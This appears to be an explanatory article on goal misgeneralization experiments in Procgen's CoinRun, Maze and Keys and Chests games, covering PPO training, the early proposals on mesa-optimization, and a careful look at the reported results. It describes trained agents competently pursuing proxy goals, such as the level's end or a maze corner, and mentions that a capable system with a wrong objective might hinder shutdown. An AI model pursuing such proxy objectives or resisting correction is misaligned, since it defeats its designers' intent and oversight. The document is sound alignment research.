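# Goal Misgeneralization Experiments in CoinRun, Maze and Keys and Chests

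## The games, the training method and the proposals before 2021

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the only reward, a coin, was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported this result and similar ones from two maze games. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills out of distribution (on test levels that differ in kind from the training levels) but uses them for a goal other than the intended one, and so earns little reward. In CoinRun the intended goal is to reach the coin, because training rewards the agent for doing so. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which earns about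 the same reward in training but much less once the coin is moved. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent loses its skills on the new levels, and dies, gets stuck or moves at random.

The authors met through the AI Safety Camp, which brings people together for research projects. They first published the experiments in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failures". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who advised them, proposed the term "goal misgeneralization".

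### Reward, policy and value estimate

The agents in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $s_t$, here an image of the game, and picks an action $a_t$, such as a jump to the right. The game then returns a numerical reward $r_t$ and the next image. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the agent reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action for the current image. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward, but the agent receives no description of what the reward is for.

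Rewards that arrive later count for less. Training aims to raise the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced CoinRun, chose $\gamma = 0.999$ because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin worth 10 then counts as about 9.5 from 50 steps away and about 6.1 from 500 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the distant coin would count for less than 0.07, and the opening moves of a long level would have hardly any effect on the return. Discounting also puts a small price on detours. An agent that wanders about before it collects its reward still gets the full amount from the game, but the delay lowers the return.

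The value estimate $V(s)$ is the agent's prediction of the discounted return from the current image. It should be high when the agent is a few steps from the coin and low when it is about to land on a saw. Researchers often call the policy the "actor" and the part of the network that produces the value estimate the "critic".

### How PPO trains both at once

The CoinRun and maze agents all learned with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm then works out for each step whether things went better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. The building block is a one-step error:

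$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value estimate is 6 for one image and 8 for the next, after a jump to the right that earned no reward. The error is $0 + 0.999 \times 8 - 6$, or about 2, so the jump counts as a good move although the game paid nothing for it. PPO adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights, which gives the advantage of the action:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

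with the sum cut off where the recorded stretch of play ends. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.95 in the experiments described here.

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. To keep one batch of play from changing the policy too much, PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one, $\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximizes the average of

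$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had probability 0.50 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.60 does not improve the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any such limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

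The value estimate learns at the same time, by reducing the squared gap between its prediction and a target, which is the old prediction plus the advantage. If the policy and the value estimate share a network, the two aims have to go into one formula:

$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 \big(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S.$$

Here $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ is the clipped policy objective, and $S$ is a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random so that the agent continues to try different actions. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

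Langosco and colleagues used a shared network. Its convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, turn the picture into a list of features. Two separate parts then use these features, one to produce action probabilities and the other to estimate value. Sharing is common when agents learn from images. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each part can benefit from features the other has learned, but training becomes harder because the two objectives may push the shared layers' weights in different directions and with different strength.

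The value estimate shapes the policy during training, through the advantages, but has no part in choosing actions afterwards. Because the policy and the value estimate each apply their own weights to the shared features, they may come to depend on different things in the image. A high value estimate near some object is therefore weak evidence that the agent will go there.

### Procgen, and why the coin stayed put

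Karl Cobbe and his colleagues at OpenAI created CoinRun out of a concern about memorization. Researchers usually trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well either by learning to play or by memorizing those levels. CoinRun uses a program to generate its levels. A number called the seed determines each level's entire layout, and a new seed produces a new level, so it is easy to keep training and test levels separate.

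With 100 training levels, their better network solved 99.4% of those levels but 66.6% of new ones. With 4,000 training levels it solved 95.9% of new ones, and with 16,000 it solved 97.8%, almost the same as its training score.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with CoinRun as the first. In every game, the agent sees a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions. In one experiment, they trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as older game benchmarks in effect do, and the agents became competent on the first several levels of most games. When the agents were tested on levels in random order, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

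In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left and has to get past saws, moving enemies and chasms to reach a single coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the episode. Levels differ in the number and type of platform sections, the position of crates, and the kind and position of obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right.

More levels cannot make up for that. Each new level is another draw from the same generator, and in every draw the coin lies at the end. Write $J_{\text{coin}}(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy on the training levels when the game pays for touching the coin, and $J_{\text{end}}(\pi)$ for its average return if the game paid for reaching the right-hand end. Because the two events practically coincide on every training level,

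$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi) \approx J_{\text{end}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

and this holds for a hundred levels as well as for a hundred thousand. The reward leaves the choice between the two goals open, and whatever the network and the training method pick up more easily decides it. The value estimate is in the same position. If it rises at the sight of the wall beside the coin, no training level will correct it, since wall and coin appear together.

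In the original CoinRun, the image is centered on the agent, so on a long level the coin is out of sight for much of the run. Until the coin comes into view, an agent pursuing it and an agent heading for the far end of the level must both keep moving right and stay alive.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies on blanked-out images of the Procgen games to measure how much reward an agent can earn without seeing anything. In CoinRun, such a policy scored 5 out of a possible 10, so a rule that makes no use of the coin can earn half the reward. Little more can be concluded from this score, because the blind policy also scored 4 out of 10 in the hard setting of Maze, where the target moves around. The Maze score is presumably due to some mazes being tiny.

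The coin's fixed position was harmless for CoinRun's designers, who wanted a simple game for measuring memorization and used the same generator for training and test levels. They also built a related game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins placed at random across each level. It was much harder, partly because the agent has to search and remember where it has been, and training took 2 billion steps, compared with 256 million for CoinRun.

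The later experiments were based on two other Procgen games, Maze and Heist. In Maze, the agent is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese in a maze that ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. The standard version puts the cheese in a random spot. In Heist, the agent collects colored keys to open locks of the same color and reach a gem. The corner of the screen shows the keys it holds.

### The common setup of the 2022 experiments

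Langosco and colleagues kept Procgen's usual training settings nearly unchanged across their games, apart from a few variants.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Input | one 64 × 64 color image per step |
| Network | IMPALA-style convolutional network, shared by policy and value estimate |
| Memory | none |
| Training levels | 100,000, hard setting |
| Length of training | 200 million steps |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.999 |
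| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 |
| Computing cost | about 30 GPU hours per run on an Nvidia V100 |

IMPALA is an earlier training system whose image network many Procgen studies borrow. In the first CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that this network solved 98.3% of unseen levels when training levels were unlimited, against 90.0% for a smaller and older network. Between updates, each training process ran 64 copies of the game for 256 steps. PPO then went through the resulting 16,384 steps three times, in batches of 2,048.

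An agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels performs almost as well on new levels as on those it trained on, so if it does badly when the coin is moved, too few training levels is not a plausible explanation.

The agents have no memory, which limits the kinds of goals they could have. The network picks each action from a single image and retains nothing from the previous one. An agent therefore cannot aim for where the cheese was last time, unless training has built that location into the weights. It also cannot make a plan and stick to it, though it may arrive at the same choice again at every step. Words like "goal" and "pursue" describe the pattern of its moves.

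### Proposals without experiments

Researchers had discussed this kind of failure informally since at least 2016, according to Langosco and colleagues, several years before anyone showed it in a trained agent. In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave it a longer treatment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They coined the word mesa-optimization for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. Such a model would search for actions that do well by its own objective, which training had produced as a by-product and which could differ from the objective the designers used.

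In a short note that August, *2-D Robustness*, co-author Vladimir Mikulik (2019) pointed out that a system can do badly in a new situation for two different reasons. It may simply break, or it may competently achieve something its designers did not want. People usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which hides this difference. Mikulik suggested two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective. In this framework, more robustness can make matters worse, because a capable system with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down, whereas a confused one would not. Mikulik did not propose an experiment and conceded that there was not yet an obvious way to measure the two axes.

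One reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested addressing the measurement problem by inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to do equally well. The more steps it needs, the more capable the original. Another reader doubted that the two axes can be separated, since any failure can be described as success at some odd objective. A robot whose planner is too weak to find the way out of a corner would then count as one whose objective is to be there. The reply was that people can usually tell incompetence from a wrong objective, and that further experiments can help where they cannot. The objection is serious for the CoinRun work, which later responded with a formal definition.

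Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment on September 23, 2019. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end, and is then tested in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might be unable to navigate the larger maze, or it might go to the end as intended. Hubinger was interested in a third possibility, that it would navigate well but go to the arrow. He proposed training with a standard method such as PPO in a setting with many possible proxies, then testing where the proxies lead to different places. The Maze experiment of 2022 took up this idea but reversed the roles, making the object the intended goal and the place the proxy. The maze itself doesn't determine which of the two is the intended goal, and one early reader of the proposal admitted to being unsure what the agent was supposed to do when the arrow moved.

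Hubinger expected that existing methods could produce the failure, though he called this assumption questionable. He guessed that agents would favor proxies that are simple to specify in terms of the input and easy to optimize. He also expected some proxies to appear sooner than others. A cleaning robot that likes to sweep cleans the room as a side effect, without foresight. A robot that wants a full dustpan has to work out that cleaning the room will fill it, and Hubinger thought agents with this kind of goal would be harder to produce.

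Two of Hubinger's conditions were open to dispute. He thought the network had to be able to run some kind of internal search, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to carry over. A researcher considering a similar experiment disagreed, arguing that a set of learned rules of thumb can also work well in new places and still lead the agent to the wrong place. The same researcher was less hopeful about simple games, because if the test maze was also larger, the agent would probably just fail to cope. Hubinger's other condition was that the setting should be natural. If the experimenter makes two rewards identical in training, it is not very surprising if the agent learns the wrong one.

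Three days after Hubinger's proposal, Matthew Barnett described a game in which an agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it steps on, any key opens any chest, each key works once, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that only hunts for keys will do well because it can hardly avoid running into chests on the way. At test, there are many keys and few chests, and the maze is much larger. Barnett hoped that the agent would gather keys easily but open few chests or none. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which was useful when food was scarce and persists now that it is not.

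Barnett also suggested a way to prove goal misgeneralization, which was to write two comparison agents by hand, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and check which of them the trained agent resembles. This is a stricter test than a low score, because an agent that navigates the maze badly would also score low but would resemble neither.

A commenter doubted that the trick would work if the agent could see the whole maze. Such an agent could learn to fetch the nearest key and then go to the nearest chest, which works well both in training and when keys are plentiful. An agent that saw only five by five cells would naturally learn to grab every visible key, and this habit would fail at test. Another participant warned that key collecting might not prove mesa-optimization, since a very simple policy could produce it. Someone else asked why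 that mattered, since the danger lies in skills that carry over while the objective does not, whatever goes on inside the network. Langosco and colleagues later took much the same position, defining goal misgeneralization by behavior and stating that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

CoinRun appears in neither Hubinger's nor Barnett's proposal. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently had the idea of demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and conceived the test with the moved coin. Using CoinRun partly addresses Hubinger's worry about rigged examples, because its designers had put the coin at the far right years earlier for reasons unrelated to goals. In the Maze experiment, however, the group had to restrict the cheese to one corner themselves.

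## CoinRun: agents that run past the coin

Koch, Langosco, Sharkey and Jacob Pfau set up and trained the CoinRun agent as part of their AI Safety Camp project. In 2021, they and James Le released the results as a preprint and as a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. Langosco and Sharkey also presented the results that year in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field.

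The group hoped that CoinRun would become as familiar an example as CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI had trained an agent to score points. That agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It scored well, but its designers had made a mistake in choosing points as the reward. In CoinRun, the designers reward exactly what they want, but the agent scores badly on that reward once the coin is moved.

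### The change of name

In 2021 the group used the term "objective robustness failure", taking "objective robustness" from a 2020 essay by Hubinger. Its counterpart was a "capability robustness failure", in which the agent loses its skills. In the 2022 paper they used Shah's suggested term, "goal misgeneralization", and added a footnote to explain that "goal" covers goal-directed behavior in general, not only a place the agent has to reach.

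In 2021 the group used the term "behavioral objective" informally for the reward that an agent's behavior suggests it is optimizing, and left a precise definition for later work. David Krueger, who joined after the preprint, proposed the definition that was later added to the paper, basing it on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. Orseau tested it in a small grid world.

The ICML paper came out in July 2022 with five authors: Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger. It already contains the definition and Orseau's test, but Orseau isn't listed because he joined after the deadline for adding authors. The online version of the paper and the slides for the conference talk list him as the sixth author.

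### Moving the coin

During training, the coin was in its usual place, next to the wall at the end of the level, and touching it earned a reward of 10. The agent got no reward for progress and was not penalized for dying, beyond losing its chance at the coin. By the end of training, it reached the coin reliably.

For the test, the group put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach, because failing to collect an unreachable coin would not be evidence about the agent's goal. The agents had never encountered a level with a moved coin. The group left the rest of the game unchanged, so the enemies, saws and chasms came from the same generator as before.

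On these levels the agent still played competently, but Langosco and colleagues say it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran or jumped into the coin on its way to the end and collected the full reward. When it missed the coin, it ended up at the far right, where, according to Shah's summary of the 2021 results, it jumped.

Reaching the end of the level has no effect in the game unless the coin is there. Under Cobbe and colleagues' rules for the original CoinRun, an episode can last up to 1,000 steps. In a test episode that Langosco and colleagues present as typical, the agent was at the end wall after about 35 steps, which would have left it plenty of time to go back. Its failure to do so is weak evidence about its goal, because training episodes ended at the coin beside the wall and gave it no practice at turning around. It also has no memory, and a coin far behind it is out of view.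 The agent also ran past coins that were in view, which is stronger evidence.

The ICML paper reports that the behavior was consistent across ten random seeds, though the final online version says "multiple" instead of "ten". A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the levels it meets. The group also tested an agent that other researchers had trained on ordinary CoinRun and published for a study of what its network responds to. It too went to the right-hand end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin. That agent had learned on the original CoinRun, which looks slightly different from the Procgen version used for the test, so its skills still worked after a small change in the graphics.

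The agent's exact goal is less certain. On a level with a moved coin, an agent would behave in nearly the same way whether its goal was to "move right", "reach the end" or "go to the tall wall". Langosco and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it enough for their purpose to show that at least one plausible proxy goal exists. They then separated moving right from reaching the wall by using a wall that the agent could pass through. In the ICML text, the run past the coin "demonstrates" that the agent had learned to move right, which the final online version softened to "suggests".

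### Why the right-hand end might win

Training rewards both goals equally, so something else must have made the agent favor one. In 2021 the group guessed that the agent learned to head right because that goal is simple in terms of actions. An agent can press right on almost every step and deal with obstacles as they come, without recognizing a small yellow object and steering toward it.

The 2022 paper explains more generally that an agent is likely to learn a proxy goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. The proxy may depend on features that the network learns more readily. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent can achieve it more often. An agent can move right at nearly any moment, but it touches the coin only once per level. This explanation is reasonable, but the moved-coin test can't confirm it because it shows only which goal the agent learned, not what made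 that goal easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues also name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, a proxy must go together with the reward in training and separate from it at test. Second, the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of moves will fail on new levels. Procgen's variety, which its designers introduced to make agents generalize better, therefore helps make goal misgeneralization possible. An agent trained on a handful of CoinRun levels would probably die on new ones before anyone could tell what goal it was pursuing.

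### Counting the failures

Average reward can't distinguish capability failure from goal misgeneralization. As an example of capability failure, Langosco and colleagues' ICML talk described corrupting the agent's view of the game by changing the contrast. An agent that can't cope with such images earns nothing, as does an agent that plays very well but leaves the coin behind. The group therefore looked at how each episode ended.

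| How the episode goes | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touches the coin | 10 | Success |
| The agent misses the coin and reaches the end | 0 | Goal failure |
| The agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either | 0 | Capability failure |

These categories are easy to apply and don't require judging what the agent was "trying" to do, but some episodes fit their category poorly. An agent that runs past the coin and then falls into a chasm just before the end counts as a capability failure, although it also left the coin behind. If an agent jumps for the coin, misses, drops to a lower platform and carries on to the right, the episode counts as a goal failure, even though the cause was a missed jump. An agent that ignores the coin but happens to run through it counts as a success.

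Accidental successes are the biggest problem because they are common. The agent has to cross the whole level from left to right, and a coin in a random reachable place will often lie on or near its path. A policy that could not see the coin would still collect a fair number of coins, so its goal-failure rate would be well below 100%. Without knowing that rate, it is hard to say whether a given result is high or low.

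### The invisible-coin baseline

Langosco and colleagues dealt with this by calculating a baseline for a policy that ignores the coin. They describe it in the text as the rate at which such a policy would capture the coin, but plot it in the graph as a failure rate. If a trained agent's goal failures match the baseline, the coin has no visible influence on where the agent goes.

Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the moved coin slightly less often than the baseline, which is how often a policy blind to the coin would miss it.

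Some bookkeeping helps in reading this result. On the test levels every episode has one of three outcomes, so if $h$ is the share of episodes in which the agent hits the coin, $g$ the share of goal failures and $c$ the share of capability failures, then

$$h + g + c = 1.$$

The same holds for the invisible-coin policy, with shares $h_0$, $g_0$ and $c_0$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

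$$h - h_0 = (g_0 - g) - (c - c_0).$$

If the two policies die or get stuck equally often, the last bracket is zero, and a goal-failure rate below the baseline means that the agent collected more coins than it would by chance. Seeing a coin would then weakly influence its actions. This would not be surprising, since a coin was in view at the end of every successful training run and the network could have learned to associate it with reward.

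$g$ could also drop below $g_0$ if the agent died slightly more often on levels with a visible coin in an odd place. Some episodes that would have ended as goal failures would then end as capability failures, so $g$ would drop even if the agent collected no more coins. We can't tell from goal-failure rates alone whether the agent is collecting more coins or dying more often.

Either way, the gap is small compared with the main effect. The agent behaves almost as if the coin were not there, and one researcher who commented on the 2021 post had no doubt that it was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The baseline result only weakens the claim that the agent ignores the coin "completely".

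### Training with some random coins

The group then trained a series of new agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. They tested all the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels cut goal failures to about a third of their rate with the coin always at the end. Larger shares reduced the rate further, but the largest drop came from the first 2%. A small number of levels with randomly placed coins affected the agent's goal far more than 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end did.

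A level with a random coin is usually a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. Let $q$ be the share of training levels with random coins, and let $h_0$ again be the chance of hitting such a coin by accident. If deaths and discounting are left aside, an agent that always fetches the coin earns 10 per level, while one that always runs to the end earns

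$$10\,\big[(1-q) + q\,h_0\big],$$

so the proxy goal costs it $10\,q\,(1-h_0)$ per level on average. With $q = 0$ this is nothing, however many levels there are. With $q = 0.02$, and supposing for illustration that an agent hits 40% of random coins by accident, the cost is 0.12 out of 10. An agent that kept running to the end would still earn almost 99% of the available reward. Training nonetheless shifted most of the behavior away from the proxy at this small price.

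Two percent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. Training lasted 200 million steps, so if no episode runs longer than 1,000 steps, the agent played at least 200,000 episodes. About 4,000 of them, and probably several times as many, would have had a randomly placed coin. The agent therefore had thousands of chances to learn that reaching the end of the level earns no reward by itself.

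The sweep also serves as a control for the original experiment. Its agents had the same kind of network and played the same game, and many more of them got the coin once a few training levels required it. This rules out the explanations that the coin is too small to make out in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, or that fetching it from odd places is too hard for a network without memory. The original agents missed the coin because their training gave them no reason to treat it differently from the end of the level.

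Training on some levels with a moved coin is a limited remedy. In the original test the agents had never seen a moved coin, but in the sweep every agent with a share of such levels above zero had trained on the kind of level used to test it. The experimenters could add the right levels because they knew that the coin's position was the problem. A developer who doesn't know which feature of the training levels the agent relies on would not know which levels to add.

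Experimenters can vary the range of places where the coin may appear, as well as how often it moves. For a 2022 replication, *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and his colleagues modified CoinRun so that they could set this range for both training and testing.

### Where the agents kept their skill

In the 2021 results, capability failures became more frequent as the share of randomly placed coins went up, which was puzzling. One reader of the post suggested that a few randomly placed coins may teach an agent, before it is competent enough, that it must do something more complicated than go right. Another possible explanation is that fetching a coin from an awkward platform is more dangerous than running past it.

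Which of these is more plausible depends on which levels the group used to count the failures, and the two accounts of the experiment differ on this. According to the 2021 post, the group ran the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted both kinds of failure there. According to the 2022 paper, it counted goal failures on the test levels but capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end. Dangerous detours can explain extra deaths on test levels. Training levels mostly involve no detour, so a rise in capability failures there would suggest that the agent had become worse at ordinary CoinRun.

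One advantage of counting capability failures on training levels is that a successful run there normally covers the entire course, which gives a more even measure of skill. On a test level the coin can appear early, and because the episode ends as soon as the agent touches it, the agent never faces the obstacles further on. An agent could look safer than it is because many of its runs are short.

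But the central claim about CoinRun is that the agent keeps its skills when the coin moves, and a failure rate from levels where the coin has not moved cannot establish that. The number of goal failures alone doesn't show how often the agent dies when the coin has moved. An agent with 60 goal failures in 100 test levels could have collected the coin in 35 of the other 40 and died in 5, which would suggest that its skills are largely intact. It could also have collected the coin in 10 and died in 30, which would suggest that moving the coin damaged its skills as well as exposing its goal.

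The 2021 description counts both kinds of failure on the test levels, so it is more direct evidence that the agent kept its skill. The goal failures counted by the 2022 method are also some evidence, because in each one the agent got past the saws, enemies and chasms to the far end of a level where the coin had been moved. If a fraction $g$ of test episodes are goal failures, at most $1 - g$ can be capability failures. Finding out whether the agent failed to get through the test levels more often than ordinary ones would require counting all three outcomes on the same set of levels. A large loss of skill is unlikely, since the group moved only the coin and left the obstacles unchanged.

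## The Maze and Keys and Chests experiments

The CoinRun result could be a special case, because running to the right is about the simplest thing an agent can learn in a platform game. Langosco and Pfau also modified two of Procgen's maze games, in which an agent has to find its way around walls and no single direction leads to the reward. In one experiment, the cheese was always in the same corner during training. In another, the agent had to choose between an object of the familiar color and one of the familiar shape. In the third, keys were scarce during training and plentiful at test. The network and training settings were the same as for CoinRun.

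### The cheese in the corner

Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm. The program starts with walls between all the cells, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall if no path yet connects the cells on either side of it. In the finished maze, exactly one route connects any two cells, so an agent that enters a wrong branch has to walk back out.

For training, the group changed the game so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner of a newly generated maze. The idea came from Hubinger's 2019 proposal. The test used the standard game, with the cheese in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. (In the 2021 preprint, Langosco and Sharkey at one point name the lower right corner, but their own figure caption has the upper right, so this is probably a slip.)

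In CoinRun, the researchers trained agents on the standard game and tested them on an altered version. In Maze, they tested agents on the standard game, which Procgen's designers built for agents to learn, so it is hard to attribute the result to strange test levels. Maze's hard setting also shows the whole maze on the screen, so the cheese was visible from the first step, whereas a CoinRun agent often can't see the coin.

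Reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes skill, because the only route is usually winding and an agent that only pressed up and right would soon hit a dead end. As in CoinRun, the agent's behavior after it arrives is less informative, because it had no practice at leaving. The agent must also have collected the cheese by accident occasionally, since the cheese sometimes lies on the route to the corner. Langosco and colleagues calculated a baseline for such accidents in CoinRun but not in Maze.

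In 2021 the group explained both results by saying that the learned goal was simple in terms of actions. One reader of the forum post objected that finding the upper right corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right. This is a good objection, because agents heading for the corner and for the cheese both have to work out a route, and differ only in where it ends. The corner may still be easier to learn than the cheese, because the agent doesn't have to locate a small object first, but this advantage should be smaller than the one the right-hand end has over the coin. The reader wondered whether a smaller advantage would also take fewer well-chosen training levels to overcome.

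### A larger region for the cheese

Langosco ran a follow-up experiment, proposed by David Krueger, in which the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right of the maze. The group varied the size of this region from 1 to 16 and tested the agents on the standard game, where the cheese can be anywhere.

Agents did better on the standard game as the region grew. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

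With a region of size 1, the cheese is always in the corner, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. With a larger region, the cheese is sometimes elsewhere. If size means the side of a square measured in cells, a region of size 5 has 25 cells, only one of which is the corner. If we ignore walls and any cheese found along the way, an agent that went to the corner and stayed there would collect the cheese on 4% of training levels. Training would strongly favor a different behavior, most obviously going to the cheese.

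But the agent can earn full reward with a smaller change, by heading for the upper right and turning toward the cheese once it gets near. In a large maze, no training level has cheese at the lower left, so the area around the upper-right corner is still a perfect guide to the cheese even though the corner cell itself is a poor one. An agent could therefore learn to recognize and fetch the cheese, but only in the part of the maze where cheese had always been. This would explain why location remained a proxy for so long, although the sweep doesn't test this directly.

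The rule also affects how we should read the improvement on the standard game. In a maze of $n$ by $n$ cells, a region with side $k$ covers a share

$$\frac{k^2}{n^2}$$

of the maze. An agent that follows the rule will find the cheese whenever it happens to lie in the region, so it succeeds on at least about this share of test levels. In the largest mazes, with $n = 25$, that is 4% for $k = 5$, 16% for $k = 10$ and 41% for $k = 16$. Its test reward rises with $k$ even though it never goes looking for cheese outside the region. Langosco and colleagues read the rise as a sign that the agent is more likely to have learned the intended goal. Part of it may simply reflect the larger region. Counting successes only on levels where the cheese lies outside the training region would separate the two.

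The smallest mazes are a further complication, because a region of size 5 covers the whole of a 5 by 5 maze. Agents therefore presumably trained on some mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. If so, they learned to look everywhere in small mazes but not in large ones.

In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels removed about two thirds of the goal failures. The coin could be anywhere in those few levels, as in the test, while the Maze agents saw the cheese slightly displaced in nearly every level. Large variation in a few levels may therefore help more than slight variation in nearly all of them, but the games differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the point or to show how many levels a correction takes. In 2025, researchers rebuilt the corner maze and varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere.

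### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent had to choose between an object and a place, and it favored the place. The second Maze experiment removed place as a cue and made the agent choose between color and shape. During training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random spot. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random spots.

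The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102. This figure excludes cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner. If some of those failures are among the remaining 11%, it chose the red line less than 11% of the time.

The exclusion makes sense in a maze without loops, where the only route to the gem may run through the line. The opposite case also occurs, however. If the gem lies on the only route to the line, an agent looking for lines will touch the gem first, and the description of the count does not exclude these episodes. We can work out how much difference this could make. Let $s$ be the chance that the line blocks the route to the gem. Since both objects are in random spots, the gem blocks the route to the line with the same chance. Now take an agent with no preference, which heads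 for each object half the time when neither is in the way, and assume that the first object it touches counts as its choice. After the exclusion, its share of gems is

$$\frac{s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2s)}{1 - s} = \frac{1}{2(1 - s)}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ this comes to 56%, and with $s = 0.2$ to 63%. To reach 89%, $s$ would have to be about 0.44, which means one object would lie on the way to the other in almost nine mazes out of ten. That could happen in a single corridor, but not in a maze with many branches. So blocked routes may have inflated the figure somewhat, but they can't have produced the preference.

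With a sample of 102, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. This accounts only for chance variation in the test levels. Training with a different random seed produces a different network, which could rely on another feature of the object, and running more test episodes with the same agent would not reveal this. The ICML paper mentions ten random seeds, which is some reassurance, but it does not break down the 89% by seed. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* later retested the result with more than 1,000 agents.

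In the 2021 version of the experiment, the agent instead trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it always went to the star according to the preprint, and "almost always" according to the forum post. Together, the two versions rule out the simple explanation that something about gems attracts the agents, since the agent chose a star over a gem in 2021 and a gem over a line in 2022. Both times, though, the agent had trained on a yellow object and chose a yellow object over a red one. These two experiments can't distinguish between a general preference for color over shape and a network that is just better at picking out yellow objects than red ones.

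It is also unclear whether the agent made a mistake. A yellow line fits "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, and a person who had seen only the training levels wouldn't know which one the designers meant. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the behavior goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward at test, so in this test someone has to decide which object gives reward before the reward can be measured.

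A reader of the 2021 post asked whether the group could make the agent generalize by shape instead, perhaps by adding other objects of the same color during training. If the maze also contained yellow gems that gave no reward, yellow alone would no longer lead the agent to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest more varied training levels or a different inductive bias, which is the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others. As with moving the coin, the designers must already know which features might stop occurring together after training.

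### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019, but it had not been built. The group built it by adapting Heist. Heist's mazes also come from Kruskal's algorithm, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the download page for the Procgen software. The new version removes the colors and the gem but still shows the agent's inventory of keys, in the top right corner of the image. As in Barnett's proposal, any key opens one chest, and only chests earn reward.

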